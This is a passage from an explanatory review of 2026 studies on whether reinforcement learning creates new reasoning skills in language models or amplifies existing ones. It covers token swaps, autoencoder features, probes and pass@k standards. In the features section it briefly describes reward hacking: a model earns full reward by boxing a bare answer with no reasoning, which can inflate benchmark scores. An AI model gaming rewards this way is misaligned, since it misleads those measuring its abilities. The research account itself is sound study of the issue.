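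Much of the gain in typical accuracy came from finishing within the token limit. Accuracy is the share of attempts that finish multiplied by the accuracy of the finished ones, so it can rise when more attempts finish, even if the reasoning is no better. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, ProRL finished 99% of its physics attempts, while its starting model finished 45%. By Yang's main calculation, this difference accounted for ProRL's entire gain of about 18 percentage points. When the starting models already had enough tokens to finish, training mostly made their finished answers more reliable.

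Language models also compared individual steps in the solutions to 57 problems that the starting models had never solved but hadn't always finished. These automated readers identified the step that made the trained model's solution work. The starting model's attempts contained that step in 56 cases, although in 24 of them it never followed the step through. Training therefore seems to have supplied few missing facts. But a model can know every step and still be unable to combine them, as in the string experiment, where the model had learned every function but couldn't nest them.

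Yang also tried to supply missing knowledge directly while training an 8-billion-parameter model on physics, for example through hints or a teacher's solutions. None of the four methods that gave usable results clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning on new problems. Training repeatedly on 60 hard problems raised the model's success rate on them from 10% to 28% but did not change its success rate on 293 other hard problems. The main runs lasted at most 60 updates, compared with about 3,000 for ProRL, so longer training might transfer better to new problems.

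### Fewer approaches, including some that looked new

Counting solved problems can't show whether a model has changed how it solves problems it could already solve. To study this, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared Qwen3-14B-Base before and after 200 steps of GRPO on mathematics. They collected 16 answers from each version to each of 240 questions from six benchmarks. A language model described the strategy in each answer, and they grouped answers that relied on the same key idea.

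After training, the average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. One coding question asks for the smallest difference between two numbers whose positions in a list are at least a given distance apart. The starting model used three approaches, but all 16 of the trained model's answers used the same one of these. It relies on binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part left to search.

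Of the trained model's 3,840 answers, 487 (12.7%) used an approach that appeared in none of the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. One coding question asks where one text pattern occurs near another. The starting model always compared the positions pair by pair, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used binary search.

A split of 11 to 0 is too uneven to be luck, so training clearly changed how often the model used binary search on this question. But the starting model could plausibly use it up to 17% of the time and still produce 16 answers without it. It had already used binary search on the other question, so the technique was not new, though applying it here might have been. Some of the 12.7% must also be chance, since a second batch of 16 answers from the starting model would contain approaches missing from the first. Counting those approaches would give a baseline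 for the 12.7%.

Cheng and colleagues explain their results with a theory in which the model first picks a strategy z for question x and then carries it out. After long training with a very small KL penalty, the model keeps only the set S(x) of strategies that the training problems support most, in their original proportions:

$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(z \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(z \mid x)}{\sum_{z' \in S(x)} \pi_0(z' \mid x)} \quad \text{for } z \in S(x)$$

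Suppose a starting model tries exhaustive search on 90% of its attempts at a question, algebra on 9% and a symmetry argument on 1%, and only the symmetry argument works. If algebra and symmetry work equally well on the training problems and search fails, training raises the share of symmetry arguments to 10%. The chance of at least one success in 64 attempts rises from 47% to 99.9%. If only search and algebra work on the training problems, the model loses the ability to solve the question.

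The theory assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it can't show whether training ever creates a new one, but it does explain how a model could solve a wider range of problems without one. This kind of widening occurred on boxnet, the box-moving puzzle on which ProRL kept a lead. Training Qwen on mathematics alone raised the share of puzzles it solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. ProRL's lead may therefore not have depended on practising puzzles.

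### Which tokens training changes

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, describes a comparison one token at a time. The researchers gave the starting and trained models the same text, written by the trained model, and compared the probabilities that each gave to the next token. If these are p and q, and m is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$\text{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, m)$$

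The divergence is 0 when both models give every token the same probability and 0.69 when they have no possible token in common. If one model gives "so" a 70% chance and "but" 30%, and the other gives "so" 20% and "but" 80%, the divergence is about 0.13.

The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with two trained versions of it, using 32 answers to each AIME 2024 problem. The divergence from the starting model was close to zero for more than 98% of tokens after training with GRPO, and for more than 83% after DAPO, which allows larger changes. Training mostly reordered tokens that the starting model already ranked highly. Where the divergence exceeded 0.1, the trained model's most probable token was among the starting model's top three more than 90% of the time for GRPO and more than 80% for DAPO.

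Some of this agreement is unavoidable, because the preceding text almost determines many tokens, such as the second half of a long word. The starting model was also given everything the trained model had written so far, which helped it predict the next token. But fine-tuning on worked solutions changed far more tokens than reinforcement learning did, so predictable text is not the only reason reinforcement learning changed so few.

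To find out whether the changed tokens mattered, the researchers let one model write an answer and inserted the other model's choices where the two diverged most. The table shows the average number of tokens changed per answer:

| Training and test | Trained model's tokens inserted | Starting model's accuracy | Starting model's tokens inserted | Trained model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, AIME 2024 | 38 | 8.2% → above 25% | 29 | 25.5% → below 8.3% |
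| GRPO, AIME 2025 | 13 | 5.3% → above 14% | 31 | 12.7% → below 4% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 280 | 8.2% → above 44% | 173 | 44.8% → below 8.5% |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 230 | 5% → above 33% | 181 | 32% → below 4.5% |

In each case, changing at most about 10% of the tokens was enough to recover or erase the gain from training. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning steers the model towards solutions it could already reach.

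### Borrowing the trained model's decisions

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to separate the effects of different kinds of token. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and a version trained with GRPO, with 16 attempts at each of 120 AIME problems. Whenever the two models' favourite next tokens differed, the researchers used the trained model's choice. Otherwise, they sampled from the starting model. They also tested simpler changes:

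| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.0% |
| Start every answer with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Start with "Alright", then use the starting model's favourite token at each disagreement | 14.7% |
| Use the trained model's favourite token at each disagreement | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |
| Insert "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5% |

Borrowing about 4% of the tokens from the trained model recovered 90.5% of the gain. "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain by itself. This is good evidence that the starting model already had some unused ability, because one word can't teach it any mathematics. The tokens borrowed later contributed more, though, and the researchers couldn't imitate them with simple rules. For example, the trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the starting model to write it at set points more than halved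 its accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to reproduce the gain by sharpening the starting model without training. They used power sampling, which raises each answer's probability to the fourth power and rescales, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Accuracy on the AIME problems from 2022 to 2024 stayed at 10%. Power sampling also makes the model's usual mistakes more likely, whereas reinforcement learning favors answers that pass a check, so this result doesn't refute the sharpening view. The method also had practical problems with long answers, and the share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

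With 256 attempts per problem, the starting and trained models each solved about 61%, while the combination of the two solved 67.5%. The combination's lead is statistically significant over the trained model but just short of significant over the starting model. The researchers caution that this doesn't show that training created new lines of reasoning, since the combination is a different system from either model.

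### Can a few tokens amount to a new strategy?

The share of changed tokens understates the size of the changes. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful answers to problems that the starting model had failed 16 times. These answers contained 9,099 visible replacements, or about 240 each. Three quarters were ordinary changes of wording, and many probably made no difference, but even a small change can redirect the rest of an answer. Answers averaged 6,217 tokens with the borrowed tokens, compared with 3,248 for the starting model alone.

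As with graph colouring, a solution can be very unlikely even if every choice in it is plausible. One of the Qwen tests inserted 13 tokens per answer. Suppose a solution depends on that many choices and the starting model makes each correctly a third of the time. It would make all 13 correctly about once in 1.6 million attempts. Finding each token among the starting model's top three therefore doesn't show that the model could find the whole solution. The odds are usually better on real problems, because a model can reach the answer in several ways and recover from a poor choice.

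The token experiments show that the starting model can carry out most of a solution once the trained model has chosen the approach, but not that the starting model could have chosen that approach itself. In the coding example, a few tokens might be enough to choose binary search over comparing every pair, which is a real change of strategy. Whether the strategy is new depends on how often the starting model would have chosen it on that problem, and counting changed tokens can't measure that.

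### Features inside the network

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent a model's internal activity using a few "features" from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers interpret each feature by looking at the text that activates it, such as arithmetic signs or the start of a new paragraph.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a single autoencoder on internal activity from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its checkpoints during GRPO, so they could follow each feature over time. Only about ten features changed substantially. The ones that grew stronger mostly marked arithmetic signs, mathematical formatting and the boundaries between steps, while the ones that grew weaker were more often about the content of the problem, such as its objects and units.

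The researchers then added the strengthened features to the starting model's activity without training it. Strict accuracy, in the table, requires both the right answer and the required tags around it:

| | Strict accuracy | Answers with the required tags |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| Starting model with added features | 19.2% | 60.0% |
| Trained model | 17.5% | 53.3% |

Accuracy changed much less when the researchers ignored the tags, so the short run had mostly taught the model to present answers it could already work out. Over another 2,000 training steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues describe this as a modest gain in reasoning, but it is a gain in typical accuracy, which the sharpening view also predicts.

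The researchers used another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, to check whether training had made unsolvable problems solvable. They found 29 school arithmetic problems that it got wrong before training and right afterwards. With 64 attempts at each, the starting model solved all 29. But the researchers had selected these problems based on a single failed attempt, in which the starting model always chose its most likely next token. With ordinary sampling, it solved them on the first try 23.5% of the time. Because the starting model could already solve these problems, the result provides little evidence about problems that it almost never solves.

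The effect of training on internal features may also depend on the difficulty of the training problems. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports changes in features linked to reasoning as well as presentation. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math models on problems of different difficulty and examined their features with an autoencoder that accounts for text order. Easy problems strengthened features for basic calculation and direct answers but weakened features for careful reasoning. Hard problems had roughly the opposite effect, while medium problems strengthened both calculation and multi-step reasoning.

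A feature that is inactive before training and active afterwards could represent an answer template rather than a new skill. In one example from the same experiments, a model answered a geometry problem by writing only "40" in a box, with no reasoning, and earned the full reward because the answer was correct. Repeatedly rewarding such responses could produce a strong feature for answering immediately, while the model learned to skip the geometry. Learning such a template can raise a benchmark score without making the model better at solving the problems.

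To test what features contribute, Du and colleagues removed them and scored the model's answers without regard to format. Removing a small set of arithmetic features substantially reduced accuracy, while removing comparable formatting features or random ones had almost no effect. The features that changed most during training were therefore not the ones that mattered most for correct mathematics.

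The absence of a new feature is not strong evidence against a new skill either, because a model could learn to use existing features in a new order, as the string model did with its functions. Du and colleagues also trained their autoencoder on activity at the end of each question, before the model began its solution, so the dictionary may lack features that become active only partway through the solution.

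### Detecting mistakes during training

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) looked for changes in how a model represents mistakes, using 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B on school arithmetic. They planted errors in correct solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number, and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect these errors from the model's internal activity.

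At every checkpoint, a probe of the model's internal activity could compare a correct solution with a flawed one and pick out the one with the error about 80% to 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The differences between checkpoints were within the margin of error. Given activity from an early checkpoint and a late one, another probe could tell which was which 93% of the time at the final answer, but did little better than chance at the reasoning steps. The researchers conclude that training changes what the model outputs but not how it represents reasoning errors.

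Over the same period, accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there may have been little internal change to find. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a gain of three problems out of 128. Bangera and Gupta's first checkpoint came after 200 steps of training, so they had no model from before reinforcement learning to compare with. This weakens their conclusion that the high coverage proves the knowledge was already there. In Du and colleagues' experiment, about 86% of the strengthening of features happened in the first 50 steps. If OLMo changed as quickly, most of the change happened before the first checkpoint.

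Steady internal change doesn't rule out a late improvement in behaviour, such as the jump in Manufactoria. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 13 training set-ups and found that most parameters moved in nearly straight lines, as did the logarithms of token probabilities. They conclude that later updates mostly strengthen changes that began early. But when the logarithm of a probability rises at a constant rate, the probability grows exponentially. If the natural logarithm rises by 0.01 per step, a behaviour that starts at one in 10,000 takes about 460 steps to reach 1%, then only 230 more to reach 10%. Wang and colleagues also measured the probabilities on text that the starting model had written, so they could have missed answers that it would almost never write.

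## New skill or rare behaviour: how the experiments draw the line

Experiments use four standards for deciding whether a skill is new, and a result can meet one but fail another. Some count a skill as new if the starting model never solves a problem within a stated number of attempts. Others look for a procedure absent from the known training data, a combination of parts the model learned separately, or success on a kind of task that wasn't in the training. Counting changed tokens or features can't settle whether a model has learned a new skill, because researchers first have to agree on what counts as one.

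### Four standards side by side

In the table, "attempts" means the most that researchers gave the starting model on each problem, unless marked as a total:

| Experiment | What counts as new | Starting model | Attempts | Reward | Evidence of absence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL on boxnet (Wu and colleagues) | Solving unsolved problems | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 16,384 | Binary and dense | 65.5% of puzzles unsolved | Share solved rises from 34.5% to 49.2% |
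| Manufactoria, HAS family (Sun and colleagues) | Solving unsolved problems | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 128 | Dense, then binary | All 100 problems unsolved | Whole test set solved |
| Bridge questions with search (Zhai and colleagues) | Solving unsolved problems | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64 | Binary | 23 of 100 questions unsolved | Five questions gained, one lost |
| Rewriting grammar (Abdulsalam and colleagues) | Using a procedure absent from the training data | Small model trained from scratch | 1,024 | Binary | No merged steps in pretraining; 32 hardest problems unsolved | Solves problems of this kind within 16 attempts |
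| String functions (Yuan and colleagues) | Combining known parts | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned | 1,024 | Binary | No nested calls in fine-tuning, but 5% success at three levels | About 30% at three levels |
| Grid programs | Combining known parts | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 512 | Binary or dense | All 500 two-level tasks unsolved | 1% or less within 64 attempts |
| Reasoning Gym games | Transfer to an untrained task | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 150 in total | Correct answer, plus a formatting bonus | No successes | 3.3% |

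Wu and colleagues searched most thoroughly for existing ability in the starting model, and Sun and colleagues found the largest improvement, but no experiment in the table combines so thorough a search with so large an improvement. If a model fails all 16,384 attempts at a problem, that rules out success rates above about 0.02%, a far tighter limit than 64 or 128 failures give. Giving the Manufactoria starting model 16,384 attempts at each of the 100 test problems would take 1.6 million answers, about as many as it generates in 2,100 training steps.

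When models get only a few attempts at each problem, either model can appear to have skills that the other lacks. In Yang's physics comparison, the trained models had 24 more attempts at problems that their starting models had failed eight times, and solved 23% of them. But the starting models also solved 27% of the problems that the trained models had failed eight times, so eight failures don't prove that a model lacks a skill.

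Researchers still need to sample from the starting model after checking its training data, because the data aren't a reliable guide to what the model can do. The grammar model may occasionally have merged steps that never appeared in its pretraining data, and Llama often failed at nesting that it had probably seen in code.

The other two standards, combining known parts and succeeding on an untrained task, are easier to meet. A model can combine known parts in a way it already managed occasionally, as Llama did at three levels. Success on an untrained task makes memorised answers less likely, but the model may have been able to do the task before training. Llama could solve some Countdown problems before any reinforcement learning on strings, so its later improvement is evidence of transfer but not of a skill it had lacked.

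### Long solutions from better single steps

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that amplifying existing skills can create a new one. As in the graph-colouring example, the success rates of independent steps multiply. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each of 20 steps right, it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds 12% of the time, which is about 127,000 times as often, even though each step is less than twice as reliable.

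Supporters of the sharpening view can say that training only made existing behaviour more frequent in this case, because the model already performed each step correctly half the time. Supporters of new skills can reply that the full solution was out of reach, since even a run with 768 rollouts per training step, as in Manufactoria, would need about 1,400 training steps to produce one success by chance. The two sides agree on the numbers but disagree about whether the skill is the single step or the whole solution.

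Wang and colleagues tested the idea by generating problems in four invented systems of calculation. In one, each element is three letters, and combining two elements means adding their letters as numbers from 0 to 25, starting again after Z, so A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO for 100 steps, using only problems with one operation, and tested them on problems with two to five operations.

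Of the test problems that a starting model had failed 128 times, 22.6% became solvable at least one time in eight. The average success rate on these was about 60%, far too high to be luck. Success on whole problems also correlated with the product of the success rates on single steps, at between 0.69 and 0.96. Some correlation is unavoidable, though, because awkward elements make both the single steps and the whole problem harder.

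The threshold of 128 attempts is too low to show that the starting model could not produce the solutions. In the paper's own example, a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, so it solves the problem in 0.24% of attempts. It has a 73% chance of failing all 128 attempts but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 8,192. In the 20-step example, even 8,192 attempts would give the model less than a 1% chance of success.

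Formatting may also explain part of the gain. The checker required an exact match with a boxed answer, and average reward started near zero even on single operations before rising sharply. The models may have learned to calculate, to present their answers correctly, or both. Scoring the starting models' answers regardless of format would help separate these effects.

The result also seems to conflict with the string experiment, in which practice on single functions did little to improve performance on nested ones. One possible reason is that these calculations repeat the same operation, so a model only has to keep applying it. With strings, it has to recall several different functions and work out their order. More reliable steps can therefore be enough only when a model already knows how to chain them.

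Training on single operations also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had already mastered, though this mostly did not happen with Qwen.

### Reweighting or creation

In May 2026, Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, proposed a criterion for separating the two. They borrow the idea of free energy from physics, where a system balances low energy against disorder. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the model balances high reward against staying close to its starting behaviour. The ideal result is

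$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here p₀ is the starting model's probability of answer y to prompt x, q is the probability after training, R is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its reward, so it can make rare answers common but can't produce one whose starting probability is exactly zero.

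The formula alone doesn't give a useful boundary, because language models give almost every answer some probability. With a β of 0.05, the relatively strong penalty in the arithmetic experiment, the formula also allows a correct answer's odds against a wrong one to grow by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. An answer with a probability of one in a million could become the model's usual response. Real training falls short of this mainly because it can't reward an answer it never samples.

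Li and Liu draw the line using a model's accessible support, which is the set of behaviours it can produce within a finite budget for sampling, search and training. They call it elicitation when training makes those behaviours more frequent, and creation when it adds new ones. Creation usually requires something that changes how the model reaches its answers, such as search, tools, new information or rewards for intermediate progress. Whether the training is called reinforcement learning or fine-tuning doesn't determine which of the two occurs, since fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can also add behaviours.

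Li and Liu ran no experiments, but we can test their criterion on two cases from earlier sections. The first is ProRL's dice puzzles, all of which the starting model could solve given enough attempts. The solutions were rare but accessible, so this case counts as elicitation under their criterion.

Manufactoria is harder to classify. The run with only a binary reward made no progress, so correct programs were practically out of the model's reach. The partial-credit phase brought them within reach, which makes it a good candidate for creation by Li and Liu's criterion. The later jump to nearly 100% was elicitation, because it only made correct programs more frequent.

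This verdict depends on the budget. If a million attempts by the starting model produced several correct programs, a researcher with a budget of that size would call the whole run elicitation. Li and Liu accept that accessibility is relative and don't propose a single way to measure it. Their criterion requires researchers to state a budget but doesn't specify which one to choose.

The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. Wang and colleagues' models improved on five-step calculations even though training never sampled answers to any, so reweighting answers to those problems can't explain the gain.

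### Measuring whole solutions and their parts

Anqi Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (November 2026) argues that the question of whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities has no general answer. Qu proposes measuring two properties of the starting model to predict what training will do.

Full-solution support is how often the model can produce a complete solution, estimated with pass@k at the largest practical k. Primitive coverage is how well it can perform the individual steps, measured by its success rate on the weakest one. The prompt for each step gives the operation and the correct input, so the model doesn't have to plan. A model that performs three steps correctly 99%, 95% and 40% of the time has a coverage of 40%.

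If the model already does well on both the parts and the full solutions, Qu expects reinforcement learning to raise single-attempt accuracy much more than success over many attempts. If the model knows the parts but rarely produces a full solution, it can learn to combine them only if training finds some successes. If training finds none, the model needs examples that combine the parts, easier problems or partial credit. If it lacks the parts too, it probably needs more training data first. If it produces full solutions but fails on the parts, that suggests a faulty test, since the model may be using a different method.

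Qu tested this on strings of five digits. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds 3 to the first digit, wrapping from 9 to 0. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each test problem used two to four operations, including both F and G, and the reward required every intermediate string to be correct. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B after different kinds of fine-tuning:

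| Fine-tuning | F alone | G alone | One attempt, before → after GRPO | 64 attempts, before → after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 100% | 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 97% | 0% | 0.3% → 17.2% | 3.3% → 37.6% |
| F and G | 100% | 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 100% | 100% | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 100% | 100% | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

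Full-solution support predicted these outcomes well. Training failed when the model had no successes and worked when it had a few. In the last row, where the model started with high support, the gain was larger on one attempt than on 64, as expected.

Primitive coverage was a weaker predictor. The model that performed each operation perfectly learned nothing, while one that scored zero on G alone improved after 300 combined examples. The second model had apparently learned to use G only within longer solutions. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that coverage improves predictions once support is known.

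Knowing the parts still seems to help a model learn from combined examples. After 100 such examples, none of the three models taught only F solved any test problem within 64 attempts. The models taught both operations solved between 7% and 63% of the problems, though they had also received more training overall, which may explain some of the difference.

A small sample of problems can give a misleading measure of support. Gemma-3-1B rose from 0% to 48% on the test problems, apparently because it could already solve about 0.3% of the training problems. If the same share of test problems is solvable, a random sample of 150 will contain none of them 64% of the time. Researchers who want to predict a run should therefore measure success on the problems it will train on, and on as many of them as is practical.

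Natural problems are harder to divide into parts than strings of digits. Qu suggests giving the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it finishes. If its success rate rises sharply after a particular step is supplied, that step is probably the obstacle. This could identify what a model is missing on a mathematics problem, but it wouldn't settle whether Gemma's rise from 0% to 48% reflected a new skill. Qu instead asks the more practical question of when training will work.

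### Proofs of open problems

In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems whose answers could not have been in any training text. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that a general-purpose reasoning model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a computer-checked proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down. These results rule out simple recall, but they don't show what reinforcement learning contributed. The Navier–Stokes effort also used about 10,000 agents at once, tools and a cached copy of the internet. Isolating the contribution of reinforcement learning would require running the same system without it, and neither announcement includes such a comparison. OpenAI measured success on the Erdős problem with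 different amounts of computation per attempt, but not at different stages of training. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release of 372 results includes prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten.

NVIDIA's *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) tracks a model's proof-writing during reinforcement learning and reports rapid improvement, but on 133 olympiad-style problems rather than open ones. The starting model had also already solved each training problem in one to three of four attempts, so the gain could easily come from sharpening.

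Researchers at Stanford, NVIDIA and elsewhere came closer by training a model on the open problem itself. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. For each problem, they compared 25,600 attempts made during training with the best of 25,600 attempts by the untrained model. The problems ask for a mathematical object that improves a numerical bound, so every valid attempt earns a score:

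| Problem | Previous record | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |

The trained model did better on all three. But the untrained model also beat the previous record on the minimum overlap problem, so a model can produce a result new to mathematics without further reinforcement learning. The trained model also had an advantage besides its training, because it could build on its earlier solutions while the untrained model made independent attempts.

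In *ThetaEvolve*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) controlled for this by letting models improve on saved programs both with and without reinforcement learning. One task was to pack 26 circles into a square to maximise the sum of their radii. Starting from the second version of ProRL, three runs with reinforcement learning reached an average of 2.35 after 200 steps, while runs without it reached 2.10 after 600. With an 8-billion-parameter model, both methods beat Google DeepMind's earlier AlphaEvolve record of 2.635863, and their best results differed by about two millionths.

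The trained ProRL model also made faster progress on other open problems without further updates, so it had learned something about improving programs in general. But reinforcement learning that always started from the original program did worse than search without training. Starting from saved programs let the model make a series of small improvements, much as partial credit did in Manufactoria.

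Both experiments measure what extra training on one problem adds to an already capable model. ProRL had been through thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, and the 8-billion-parameter model had learned from DeepSeek-R1. Neither shows what the models could have discovered without that earlier training.
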